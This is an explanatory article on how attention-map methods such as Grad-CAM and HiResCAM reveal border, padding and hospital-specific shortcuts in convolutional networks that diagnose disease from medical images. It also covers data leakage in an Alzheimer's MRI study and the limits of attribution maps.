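# Using attention maps to find border and padding shortcuts in convolutional diagnostic networks

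## Diagnostic networks, attention maps and shortcuts

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to classify images, and researchers have trained many to diagnose disease from X-rays, retinal photographs and brain scans. A diagnostic network can reach high accuracy by relying on something other than the disease, such as the black margin around a scan or the outline that preprocessing leaves behind. One way to detect such a shortcut is to compute an attention map, a heat map showing how much each image region contributed to the network's output.

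A Costa Rican study of Alzheimer's disease illustrates both the method and its limits. In *A Low-Cost Three-Dimensional DenseNet Neural Network for Alzheimer's Disease Early Discovery*, Solano-Rojas and Villalón-Fonseca (2021) trained a three-dimensional network on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). They used only free tools so that clinics in developing countries could use the result. The network sorted scans into five classes: cognitively normal, early mild cognitive impairment, mild cognitive impairment, late mild cognitive impairment, and Alzheimer's disease. Its mean accuracy was 0.86, and its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), pooled over the classes, was 0.91. AUC is the chance that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5. Performance varied between classes.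 The network correctly labelled 99% of the Alzheimer's scans but only 51% of the late mild cognitive impairment scans, and about four in ten of the scans it labelled as Alzheimer's belonged to another class.

Solano-Rojas and Villalón-Fonseca then computed attention maps. In a patient with Alzheimer's disease, the map highlighted areas of atrophy, the loss of brain tissue that the disease causes. But sometimes the maps highlighted the skull, or even the space outside it. The researchers concluded that attention maps had potential as debugging tools. They suspected that the skull added noise and proposed masking out everything except the brain, but they did not test this.

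### What the network computes

A scan enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). A filter is a small block of weights, often 3 × 3 × 3, that slides across this grid. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the voxel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. Each layer has many filters, each producing its own feature map. The next layer's filters run over those maps, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Between some layers, pooling shrinks the maps by replacing each small neighbourhood with its average or maximum. In a DenseNet, the design used in Costa Rica, each layer also receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block.

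At the end, a typical network of this family averages each remaining feature map down to a single number and computes a score for every class:

score(c) = b(c) + Σₖ w(c,k) · m(k)

Here m(k) is the average of feature map k, w(c,k) is the learned weight of that map for class c, and b(c) is a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the diagnosis. Training adjusts the filters and weights until the correct class tends to score highest on the labelled scans.

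This calculation doesn't take anatomy into account. The average m(k) covers every position in the map, including the corners, so a response at the skull raises a class score as much as an equally strong response in the hippocampus, a memory structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. A clinician would focus on a region of interest, the structure to examine for the diagnosis, such as the hippocampus for Alzheimer's disease, the lungs for pneumonia or the optic disc for glaucoma. The network starts with no preference for these regions unless someone builds one in.

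Two kinds of padding add borders to the data a network processes. In input padding, developers add pixels, usually black, around an image to give it the size or shape the network needs. In feature-map padding, the network adds values, usually zeros, around its internal maps at each convolutional layer to preserve their size.

Solano-Rojas and Villalón-Fonseca padded non-square input slices with black voxels and resized every scan to a cube of 256 voxels a side. They then cropped every cube to the same rectangular box to discard the black edges and keep the brain. Because the box was not fitted to each person's anatomy, the cropped scans could still include the skull and some of the surrounding air.

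### What an attention map displays

An attribution method computes an attention map from a trained network. The word "attention" is loose here, since such a map can be computed for a DenseNet without a trained attention layer. *M3D-CAM* (Gotkowski, Bucher and colleagues, 2020) describes the software that the Costa Rican study used, and defines its maps as showing the regions of the input that most influenced the prediction at a certain layer. The layer matters in practice because deep feature maps are coarse after several rounds of pooling, and one highlighted patch can cover both the surface of the brain and the bone next to it.

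Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method, combines the feature maps of a chosen layer according to how strongly the class score responds to them. The 2021 study used a variant, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that coarse map by a second map with pixel-level detail. Using this variant weakens the skull finding somewhat, because Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed when they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, while plain Grad-CAM maps did change. The boundary of a head against dark air is a sharp edge, so some of the highlighting there may have come from the edge itself.

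Even a faithful attention map shows only which part of the image influenced the network's output. If the map highlights the temporal lobe, the network could be measuring shrunken tissue there, or it could equally be detecting the image grain of a particular scanner.

### Shortcuts, and why a same-source test misses them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not evidence of the disease, so it can fail on other data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trace shortcuts in medical images to acquisition protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalances and the routines of individual hospitals. They note that researchers also call this phenomenon spurious correlation, confounding or Clever Hans behaviour.

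Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture. It answered correctly as long as those cues were present. The comparison suits diagnostic networks because nobody cheated, and more sums of the same kind from the same handler would have produced more correct answers.

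Developers usually divide one collection of scans at random into a training set and a test set, so a shortcut that works on the first usually works on the second. Suppose 90% of the diseased scans in the collection have a black margin and only 10% of the healthy ones do. The rule "margin means disease" is then right for about 90% of the scans in both sets. But at a hospital whose software pads every image with a black margin, a network that follows this rule would classify every patient as diseased.

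As a toy example of a shortcut, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small, fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the positions changed. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or position all fit the original pictures, so more pictures from the same source could not have distinguished between them. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network's design would prevent it from taking this particular shortcut, but feature-map padding complicates that claim. Their medical example is a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly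 on those from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The usual remedy is an external test, which evaluates the model on images from hospitals or devices that supplied no training data. Such tests are rare in this field. Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026), in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed 278 studies and found that only about 4% had evaluated their models on a truly independent external cohort. An external test will not expose a shortcut that also holds at the new hospital.

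### What the maps could not show in the Alzheimer's study

The Costa Rican study had no external test, and its internal test may have included patients whose other scans were used for training, a problem that no attention map would have exposed. Solano-Rojas and Villalón-Fonseca write that the training set, 75% of the data, "was taken randomly from the full data set". They count scans throughout, starting with 5,556 and keeping 5,370 after they dropped a sixth class of people with memory concerns but no measurable impairment. They don't give the number of patients or describe any step that kept each patient's scans together.

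That omission matters in ADNI because the archive contains scans of the same people taken over years. ADNI's *Multisite Scanning Manual* (2010) schedules four visits for participants with Alzheimer's disease, five for healthy controls and six for those with mild cognitive impairment. If each scan has a 75% chance of being assigned to the training set, then for a test scan from a patient with four scans, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set. A network can then score well by matching the scan to the person and reproducing that person's label. Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage, meaning that information from the test set has reached the training process.

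The final evaluation adds a second overlap. The researchers divided "the entire dataset" into four parts of 1,342 or 1,343 scans, tested on each part, and did this four times, for 16 runs. The four parts add up to 5,370 scans, so they include the scans used for training. Solano-Rojas and Villalón-Fonseca mention no retraining between runs. If they tested one finished network, as the description suggests, it had already trained on about three quarters of the scans behind the 0.86. If they retrained it for every run, the first overlap remains, because they still divided the data by scan.

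It is unknown how much this inflated the result, but other experiments give an idea of the range. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, judged that more than half of the 32 studies they surveyed may have had some form of leakage. They cite one comparison in which splitting repeated scans by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, found a larger effect in networks that classify single slices. They assigned the diagnoses at random, so there was nothing to learn, but still measured about 96% accuracy when slices of the same brain were in both the training and test sets. When they kept all of each patient's slices in the same set, accuracy was 50%.

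The closest match to the Costa Rican design comes from Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, who trained a 3D DenseNet-121 on repeated ADNI scans in three classes:

| How Rumala split the scans | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| By visit, so patients recur | 97% | 39% |
| By patient | 67% | 42% |

Guessing would give 33%. The thirty-point advantage of the leaky split disappeared on new patients, and the small remaining difference between the two rows was not statistically significant. Rumala also compared Grad-CAM maps and found that, for correctly classified Alzheimer's scans, the network from the visit-level split had more highlighted areas outside the brain. This is only weak evidence that the Costa Rican skull maps have the same explanation, although they could, since the shape of a person's head changes little between visits. Rumala's main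 data set had 111 people, the paper showed only a few example maps, and on misclassified scans the highlighting spread into the background whichever way the data had been split.

The five labels may also correlate with the scanner's magnetic field strength. ADNI (2018) reports that it scanned mainly at 1.5 tesla in its first phase, from 2004 to 2009, and at 3 tesla in later phases. According to ADNI's *Diagnostic Cohorts*, it divided mild cognitive impairment into early and late only in the phases called ADNI-GO and ADNI2, both at 3 tesla, and used the undivided label "mild cognitive impairment" in its first and third phases. A network that detected field strength could therefore separate many scans with the undivided label from early and late ones without measuring any atrophy.

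Networks can pick up traces of this kind. In *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, three standard 3D networks identified the scanner's manufacturer from ADNI scans with an average accuracy above 98%, and the analysis in *DSMRI* separated 1.5-tesla from 3-tesla brain scans by their image features. We can only guess whether the Costa Rican network did anything similar, but its precision of 0.98 for plain impairment, which differs only subtly from the neighbouring classes in clinical terms, would be consistent with that. A scanner trace would probably spread over the whole image, including the brain, so a map of it could look anatomically sensible.

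Removing the skull would not have removed every cue either. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) used scans that contained only the brain, and their networks still identified a person's sex with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.87 or higher. When they tied sex to diagnosis in the training data and reversed the link in the test data, diagnostic performance dropped. Inspecting the maps by eye did not explain the drop, because it revealed no conclusive common pattern. A relation emerged for most of their comparisons only after they ranked brain regions statistically across many scans.

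### The questions a debugger must answer, in order

Someone who sees colour at the edge of an attention map has four things to establish.

1. Is there a border pattern? A handful of chosen slices cannot settle this. The pattern has to recur across the data set, preferably more in one class than in another.
2. Does the output depend on it? The direct check is an intervention test, which changes the border, leaves the rest of the image alone and measures how far the class scores move.
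3. Is the dependence illegitimate? Atrophy widens the fluid-filled space between brain and skull, so a network that responds to the brain's outer edge may be measuring the disease.
4. Did the correction work? A cleaner map is weak evidence of that. The corrected network also has to hold up on patients, and preferably hospitals, that it has never met.

Solano-Rojas and Villalón-Fonseca had a partial answer to the first question from the images they inspected, and went straight to a remedy. If they had masked the skull and accuracy had fallen, they could not have said whether the cause was the loss of a shortcut, the loss of real evidence near the brain's surface, or the new outline that a mask creates. If accuracy had stayed at 0.86, the overlap between training and test patients could have been the reason.

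## How image borders and tissue edges come to predict a diagnosis

A strip of black pixels contains no anatomy, but a network can still use it to predict a diagnosis in two ways. The strip may be wider or more common in images of sick patients than in images of healthy ones, which makes it a diagnostic shortcut by itself. A strip that is the same in every image may instead serve as a landmark for locating a structure within the frame. The structure's location then helps predict the diagnosis only if people frame images of sick and healthy patients differently.

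### Black bars that differ between hospitals

Input padding adds black bars whose width depends on the original shape of the image. Stretching each image to fit would avoid the bars but distort the anatomy. For a network that takes 224 × 224 pixels, a square scan gets no bars, while a scan of 1,800 × 2,400 pixels shrinks to 168 × 224, and two black bars of 28 columns each fill the remaining 56 columns.

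Suppose hospital A is a referral centre that produces scans of 1,800 × 2,400 pixels, hospital B runs a screening programme with square scans, and each contributes 1,000 scans to a data set. A rule that reads only the bars, "bars mean disease", would do this:

| Hospital | Black bars | Diseased | Healthy | Scans the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| B | No | 100 | 900 | 900 |
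| Both | | 900 | 1,100 | 1,700 |

The rule classifies 85% of the scans correctly, compared with 55% for answering "healthy" every time. It correctly labels 89% of the diseased scans and 82% of the healthy ones. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of those two figures, here 0.85. Within either hospital, the rule gives every scan the same answer, so its AUC there is 0.5.

The rule is accurate only because the two hospitals have different disease rates. If the rates were the same, the rule would be right half the time, no matter how visible the bars were.

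A gap this large occurred in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the source of the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues used as their medical example. The study pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, with a pneumonia rate of 34.2%, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, with a rate of 1.2%. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled them counted pneumonia more liberally. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

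To isolate the effect, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on test images pooled from both and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

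The same thing can happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network classified their images by department without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient group and 32.8% in the emergency group.

Borders supplied only part of the hospital cue. Zech and colleagues mapped which regions identified an X-ray as the NIH's. The corners contributed especially strongly, but on average 36 of the 49 regions were each enough for at least 95% certainty. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cropped chest X-rays from four public data sets to their central 8 × 8 pixels. A network trained on these crops still distinguished two of the data sets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. Cropping off the margins would therefore leave plenty of hospital information in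 the image.

Compton and colleagues also measured the harm from pooling hospitals' images. They trained networks on one hospital's images, then on images from that hospital and a second one, and tested both versions on both hospitals. In 47 of the 108 combinations of disease and hospitals, adding the second hospital's images lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis the hospital cue would have predicted correctly and fell for the rest.

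Image shape can also separate the classes within a single published data set. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) examined a mammography collection from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. They gave a simple classifier only the width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio of each image, and tested whether it could separate images that radiologists had graded negative from those graded suspicious or highly suggestive of cancer. The AUC was 1.00 on their own copy of the data set and 0.979 on a public one. In their copy, no image from the suspicious grades had the same dimensions as any negative image. Most negatives measured 2,816 × 3,584 pixels and most of the others 467 × 578. If a developer padded these to squares and shrank them to 224 pixels, the typical negative would have 48 black columns and the typical suspicious image 43, a difference few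 people would notice.

Stretching the images to 224 × 224 would avoid the bars, but it did not remove the cue. Four measures of texture, such as sharpness and contrast, still separated the resized images in the public copy by label with an AUC of 0.847. Toufah and colleagues think resampling can't make two sets of files equivalent, because they started with different amounts of detail. They measured how much label information was available but did not train a diagnostic network to see how much of it the network would use. They also have a commercial interest, since all three work for a mammography software company and two have applied for a patent on related checks.

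When developers crop an image to the tissue, the dimensions of the crop depend on the patient's anatomy, and so do any black bars added afterwards. In CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised mammography films, image dimensions predicted malignancy with a mean AUC of 0.654 over repeated splits of the data, but the AUC was below 0.60 on both official test sets. Toufah and colleagues note that image size in this dataset may partly reflect breast size, the film digitiser or the hospital. The edges of such a crop can reflect both anatomy and equipment, as can the outline that a mask leaves around a brain.

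Instruments can also add borders, as when a dermoscope, the magnifier that dermatologists hold against the skin, leaves dark corners around the lesion. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, compiled labels for about 4,000 images of skin lesions and found black frames in 26% of the malignant ones and 5% of the benign ones. The frame is a weak cue, since a rule based only on it would be right for about 60% of that sample. Yet when the researchers inserted frames into every test image, 26% of a trained DenseNet's diagnoses changed, and 99% of those changes were from benign to malignant.

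The network may have learned the unequal frequencies, but another experiment suggests a second explanation. In *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images without dark corners and tested it on images that had them. Adding artificial dark corners to the training images raised the share of benign lesions that the network classified correctly. The original network could not have learned to link dark corners with melanoma, because its training images had none. Unfamiliar dark areas may simply resemble dark lesions. The changed diagnoses of Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues therefore show that the output depended on the frame, but the cause of that dependence is less certain.

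Borders can be informative in ordinary photographs too. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier that had learned to associate a border without structure with aeroplanes.

### How feature-map padding marks the edge

Padding a feature map with zeros lets a 3 × 3 filter centre on its edge pixels. Without padding, every layer would trim one pixel from each side of the map. The zeros also alter the filter's output near the edge.

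A 3×3 averaging filter, with every weight equal to 1/9, shows the effect on a constant image of ones. In the interior, the filter averages nine ones and returns 1. At an edge, three of the nine values are padding zeros, so it returns 6/9, or 0.67. At a corner, five are zeros, so it returns 4/9, or 0.44. The output therefore has lower values along its border, even though the input is uniform.

A second layer puts new zeros around this output and averages again. Away from the corners, a position on the edge now combines three zeros, three values of 0.67 and three ones, which gives 0.56. One row further in, the filter covers three values of 0.67 and six ones, which gives 0.89. A third layer continues the pattern:

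| Position, away from corners | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge row | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Second row | 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Third row | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Fourth row | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The affected band widens by one row per layer, and the values within it indicate the distance to the edge. Layers that shrink the map extend the band much faster. Once a network has reduced a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 map, each row of the map corresponds to 32 rows of the image, and 24 of the 49 cells lie on the outer ring.

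A low value could come from dark tissue as well as from zero padding. A network with many filters can tell them apart because rows of exact zeros are unusual in natural data. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) makes this argument precise for image generators that work on noisy images. In such an image, any given pixel has zero probability of being exactly zero. A patch containing exact zeros must therefore lie at the border, and the arrangement of the zeros narrows down where.

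#### The blind spot in a traffic-light detector

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated why a detector found a small traffic light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next, although the scene had shifted only slightly. They fed the detector an image of all zeros and averaged the feature maps in each layer. The first map was flat because the padding was also zeros. By the second layer, the constants the network adds to its sums had made the interior non-zero, and a border one pixel wide stood out. The border grew thicker in deeper layers, and lines eventually spread inwards from the edges.

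Near the top of the image, these lines raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light". A clearly visible light in that band got a detection score of 7%, and moving the whole scene up or down made it detectable again. Alsallakh and colleagues then replaced the zeros with mirror padding, which fills the margin with reflected values from the map, and retrained the detector. Its average precision rose from 49.6% to 57%, counting a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least half.

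They also found that networks often apply the zeros unevenly. For example, a layer may halve the map by moving a 3 × 3 filter two pixels at a time. With one column of zeros on each side, a 224-pixel map becomes 226 columns wide. The filter starts on columns 1 to 3 and, after 111 moves, ends on columns 223 to 225, so it covers the zeros on the left but not those on the right. The same thing happens at every later halving because the next maps are also an even number of pixels wide (112, 56, 28 and 14). During training, the filters cover zeros more often on the left and at the top, and some develop lopsided weights.

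The remedy is to add one pixel to the input's height and width. A 225-pixel map with padding is 227 columns wide, and the filter's last step covers exactly the last three. For networks with five such halvings, the side of the input must be one more than a multiple of 32. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers of everyday photographs at 225 × 225, filling the extra row and column with pixels that added no information. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, for example from 75.65% to 76.01% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. The right size depends on the network's design. The VGG family halves its maps without padding, so 224 pixels works well for it. The extra pixel only makes the padding symmetrical, so zeros still mark every edge.

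#### Reading position out of a trained network

A network may show border effects without encoding position in a usable form. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested whether trained networks encode usable position information. They froze the networks' weights and added a small readout, a single 3 × 3 filter layer without padding. The readout had to produce the same map for every photograph, one that brightened steadily from one side to the other. Image content didn't help with this task, so the readout could succeed only if the frozen features contained position information.

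For the horizontal map, the correlation between the readout's output and the target was 0.93 with features from ResNet-152, 0.74 with features from VGG16, and 0.01 with the raw photographs. Deeper layers held more position information. The correlation was 0.10 with features from the first block of VGG16 and 0.66 with features from the fifth, which is consistent with a band that widens with each layer.

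Removing the padding from VGG16 cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. That comparison is slightly unfair because the network had been trained with padding, so Islam and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch with each type of padding and with none. The correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.21 with reflection padding and 0.20 without padding, so reflection padding did little better than none.

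A convolutional network with zero padding has location information in its deep features, so it could in principle use the location shortcut from the toy example of stars and moons.

In a second experiment, Islam and colleagues pasted small photographs at varying positions on a large canvas and trained networks to classify them. On the largest white canvas, accuracy was 79.7% with feature-map padding and 24.9% without it. On a black canvas of the same size, the network without feature-map padding still reached 78.8%. The black pixels were exactly zero, the same value that feature-map padding would have added around each photograph. The black bars around a padded scan can play a similar role if black is still zero when the scan enters the network. Many developers first subtract the average brightness, which makes zero mid-grey instead.

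#### Filters that respond to padding

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, looked for individual filters that detect padding. They recorded each filter's outputs along the four borders and in the centre, and measured how much the distributions differed. An ordinary edge detector also responds to the boundary between image and padding, so they then compared the border outputs with only the most extreme outputs from the centre. They counted a filter as padding-aware if its border outputs stood out in both comparisons.

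About 2% of the filters the researchers examined qualified: 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet. A slightly looser threshold raised the ResNet-50 count to 193. Roughly three quarters of these filters responded to a single side of the image. In the filters the researchers inspected closely, the border response disappeared when they switched the padding from zeros to reflected values.

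They then switched only the 81 filters in ResNet-50 to reflected padding. The network's average confidence changed by more than about 7% for 37 of the 1,000 classes, whereas the same change to 81 randomly chosen filters had little effect on most classes. Even among the 5,000 images whose scores changed most, the predicted class changed for only 67. In ordinary photographs, then, these filters affect the network's confidence much more often than its predicted class.

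Some of a network's response to image edges may correct for errors caused by padding. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compared zeros with more realistic padding in networks trained to increase image resolution. Zeros are a very poor estimate of what lies beyond the edge, yet the networks learned to reduce the extra error near the border to roughly the same level with every padding method. Overall error was slightly higher with zeros, which is consistent with the correction using some of the network's capacity. The result comes from one design and one task, but it is a reason not to treat every edge-sensitive filter in a diagnostic network as evidence of a shortcut.

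### When framing gives position a meaning

Position starts to predict labels when people frame their images consistently. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with networks that outline skin lesions by labeling every pixel as lesion or background. Photographers usually center the lesion and include all of it, so pixels near the edge are almost always background. These pixels also have padding zeros nearby, so a network can learn to associate the zeros with background.

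Lin and colleagues used ISIC2017, a public data set of skin images, to train two versions of a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, with zero padding. They trained the first on the original images. For the second, they cut every image into quarters and kept one at random, so lesions often ran up to the edge of the picture. They scored the results in rings at increasing distances from the centre, using the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas.

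The network trained on centred images scored steadily lower towards the edge, where it labelled hardly any pixels as lesion. The network trained on random quarters kept a high score across the image. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend random cropping during training. They expect padding with mirrored or repeated edge values to help less, because those patterns are also recognisable and the data would still link the edge with background.

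The experiment is strong evidence that centred framing caused the failure, but weaker evidence for padding's role, because the researchers did not train the same network without zero padding. Cropping also enlarged the lesions, since every quarter was scaled up to the same 256 × 256 pixels, so some of the improvement may have come from training on larger lesions. Lin and colleagues plotted the centres of the marked structures in data sets of lung nodules, brain tumours and prostates, and found that they were also concentrated in the middle.

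Position could predict the label here because each pixel has its own label. A diagnostic network gives one label to a whole image, and the zeros that pad its feature maps are the same for every patient. A rule based only on those zeros would give everyone the same score, for an AUC of 0.5. Position can affect a diagnosis only in combination with image content whose placement differs between the classes.

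The framing of a retinal photograph can predict a diagnosis. Suppose a glaucoma clinic centres its photographs on the optic disc, while a screening programme centres them on the macula, the area of sharpest vision, so that the disc lies to one side. Both contribute the same number of photographs, and 60% of the clinic's patients have glaucoma, compared with 5% of those screened. The rule "disc in the middle means glaucoma" is then right for 60% of the clinic's photographs and 95% of the programme's, or 77.5% overall. A network can apply this rule even if all the photographs have the same dimensions and identical borders, because the padding gives it a reference point for locating the disc.

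If every site framed its images the same way, information about position could be harmless or even useful to a network. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues give retinal photographs as an example of fixed framing, where padding could help a network put structures in context. They expect padding to cause trouble where framing varies between devices.

A border that carries class information can affect a diagnosis even in a network without feature-map padding. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues inserted black frames into images and tested three networks, including a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers and therefore no such padding. The frames affected the transformer most, changing 67% of its diagnoses, all from benign to malignant.

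## Choosing and computing an attention map

Attribution methods measure different things, so two of them can colour the same border differently without either being wrong. They also differ in the amount of computation they need, which is easiest to count in passes through the network. A forward pass computes the class scores from an image. A backward pass starts from one class score and computes gradients, the rates at which that score changes as a pixel or an activation (a single value in a feature map) changes slightly.

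| Method | What a high value means | Cost per image | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping (CAM) | This cell of the last feature maps added a lot to the class score | One forward pass | One cell, often 32 pixels wide |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps that raise the score on average are active here | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | One cell of the chosen layer |
| HiResCAM | The activations here, each multiplied by its own gradient, have a large sum | Same as Grad-CAM | One cell of the chosen layer |
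| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | A rule for dividing up the score gave this pixel a large share | One forward and one full backward pass | One pixel |
| Occlusion | The score falls when something covers this patch | One forward pass per patch position | One patch |
| SHAP over patches | Adding this patch raises the score, on average over combinations of the other patches | Often hundreds or thousands of forward passes | One patch |

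### Weighting the feature maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping for networks that average their final feature maps, as in the score formula given earlier. The map uses the same weights w(c,k) but applies them before the averaging, to the activation A(k,i) of feature map k at each cell i:

CAM(c,i) = Σₖ w(c,k) · A(k,i)

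Averaging these values over the Z cells of the map gives back the class score:

score(c) = b(c) + (1/Z) Σᵢ CAM(c,i)

The score is the average of the map's cells plus the constant b(c). If the cells of a 7 × 7 map add up to 196, they contribute 196/49 = 4 points to the score. If the 24 cells in the outer ring add up to 98, the border region contributes 98/49 = 2 of those 4 points.

Other networks have no single weight per feature map. VGG16, for example, passes its last feature maps through three fully connected layers, in which every position has its own weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weights with averaged gradients:

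1. Run the image forward and choose a class score, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities.
2. Run backward to the chosen layer to get g(k,i), the gradient of the score with respect to A(k,i).
3. Average the gradients over each feature map: α(k) = (1/Z) Σᵢ g(k,i).
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: Grad-CAM(i) = max(0, Σₖ α(k) · A(k,i)).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and lay it over the image as colour.

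Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero to keep only the features that raise the score. Without that step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the chosen class and located objects less accurately. However, the step can hide a shortcut, because a border that lowers the disease score disappears from the disease map. A second map for the healthy class, or a single map for the difference between the two scores, solves this problem. Grad-CAM can produce both because it works for any output that has a gradient.

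### When Grad-CAM highlights the wrong cell

Averaging the gradients discards their positions. Consider one feature map with two cells, one over a lesion and one over the image border, in a network whose score is simply the sum of each activation times its gradient:

| | Lesion cell | Border cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient | 2 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM: activation × average gradient (0.5) | 1 | 1.5 |
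| Actual contribution: activation × own gradient | 4 | −3 |

The border lowers the score, even though it looks strongest in the Grad-CAM map. The score is 4 − 3 = 1, and it would rise to 4 if the border activation were zero.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed skipping the average:

HiResCAM(i) = Σₖ g(k,i) · A(k,i)

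In the example this gives 4 and −3. They argue that when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the class score is a constant plus the sum of every activation times its own weight. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is that weight, so the products in the HiResCAM formula are the terms that the network adds up. A cell with a positive value therefore raised the score by that amount.

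The usual display can still mislead because the software sets negative values to zero. The border cell goes from −3 to blank, and a reader could conclude that the border doesn't matter, when in this example it greatly lowers the class score.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the problem on a network that could not use part of the image. They modified VGG16 and permanently zeroed the weights that connect the bottom nine of its 14 rows of final cells to the rest of the network. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of a 224-pixel image, 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% when those weights were not zeroed.

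They then made 100 composite pictures, each with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the dead strip. Grad-CAM highlighted the second animal too. They measured a map's strength as the square root of the sum of its squared values. On average, the strip had 22.7% of the whole map's strength, whereas a completely uniform map would have scored 49%. Six related methods scored between 19.9% and 51.7%, and HiResCAM scored zero.

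They also proved a version of this for a small network with random weights, half of them masked. There, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, whether or not the network uses that region, and its guaranteed minimum rises with the brightness of the patch. This suggests that Grad-CAM is more likely to falsely highlight white lettering at the edge of an X-ray than a black bar. But the proof covers only untrained networks with one convolutional layer and no bias terms.

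In medical images, the error can make the map highlight the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin show examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have looked for a shortcut that the network did not use.

#### Where HiResCAM's guarantee stops

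The guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer, and only if a single fully connected layer follows it. At earlier layers, or in networks with more layers after the convolutions, the products are no longer the terms of the score. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient-based method that has such a guarantee for every network design and gives clearly different maps for different classes.

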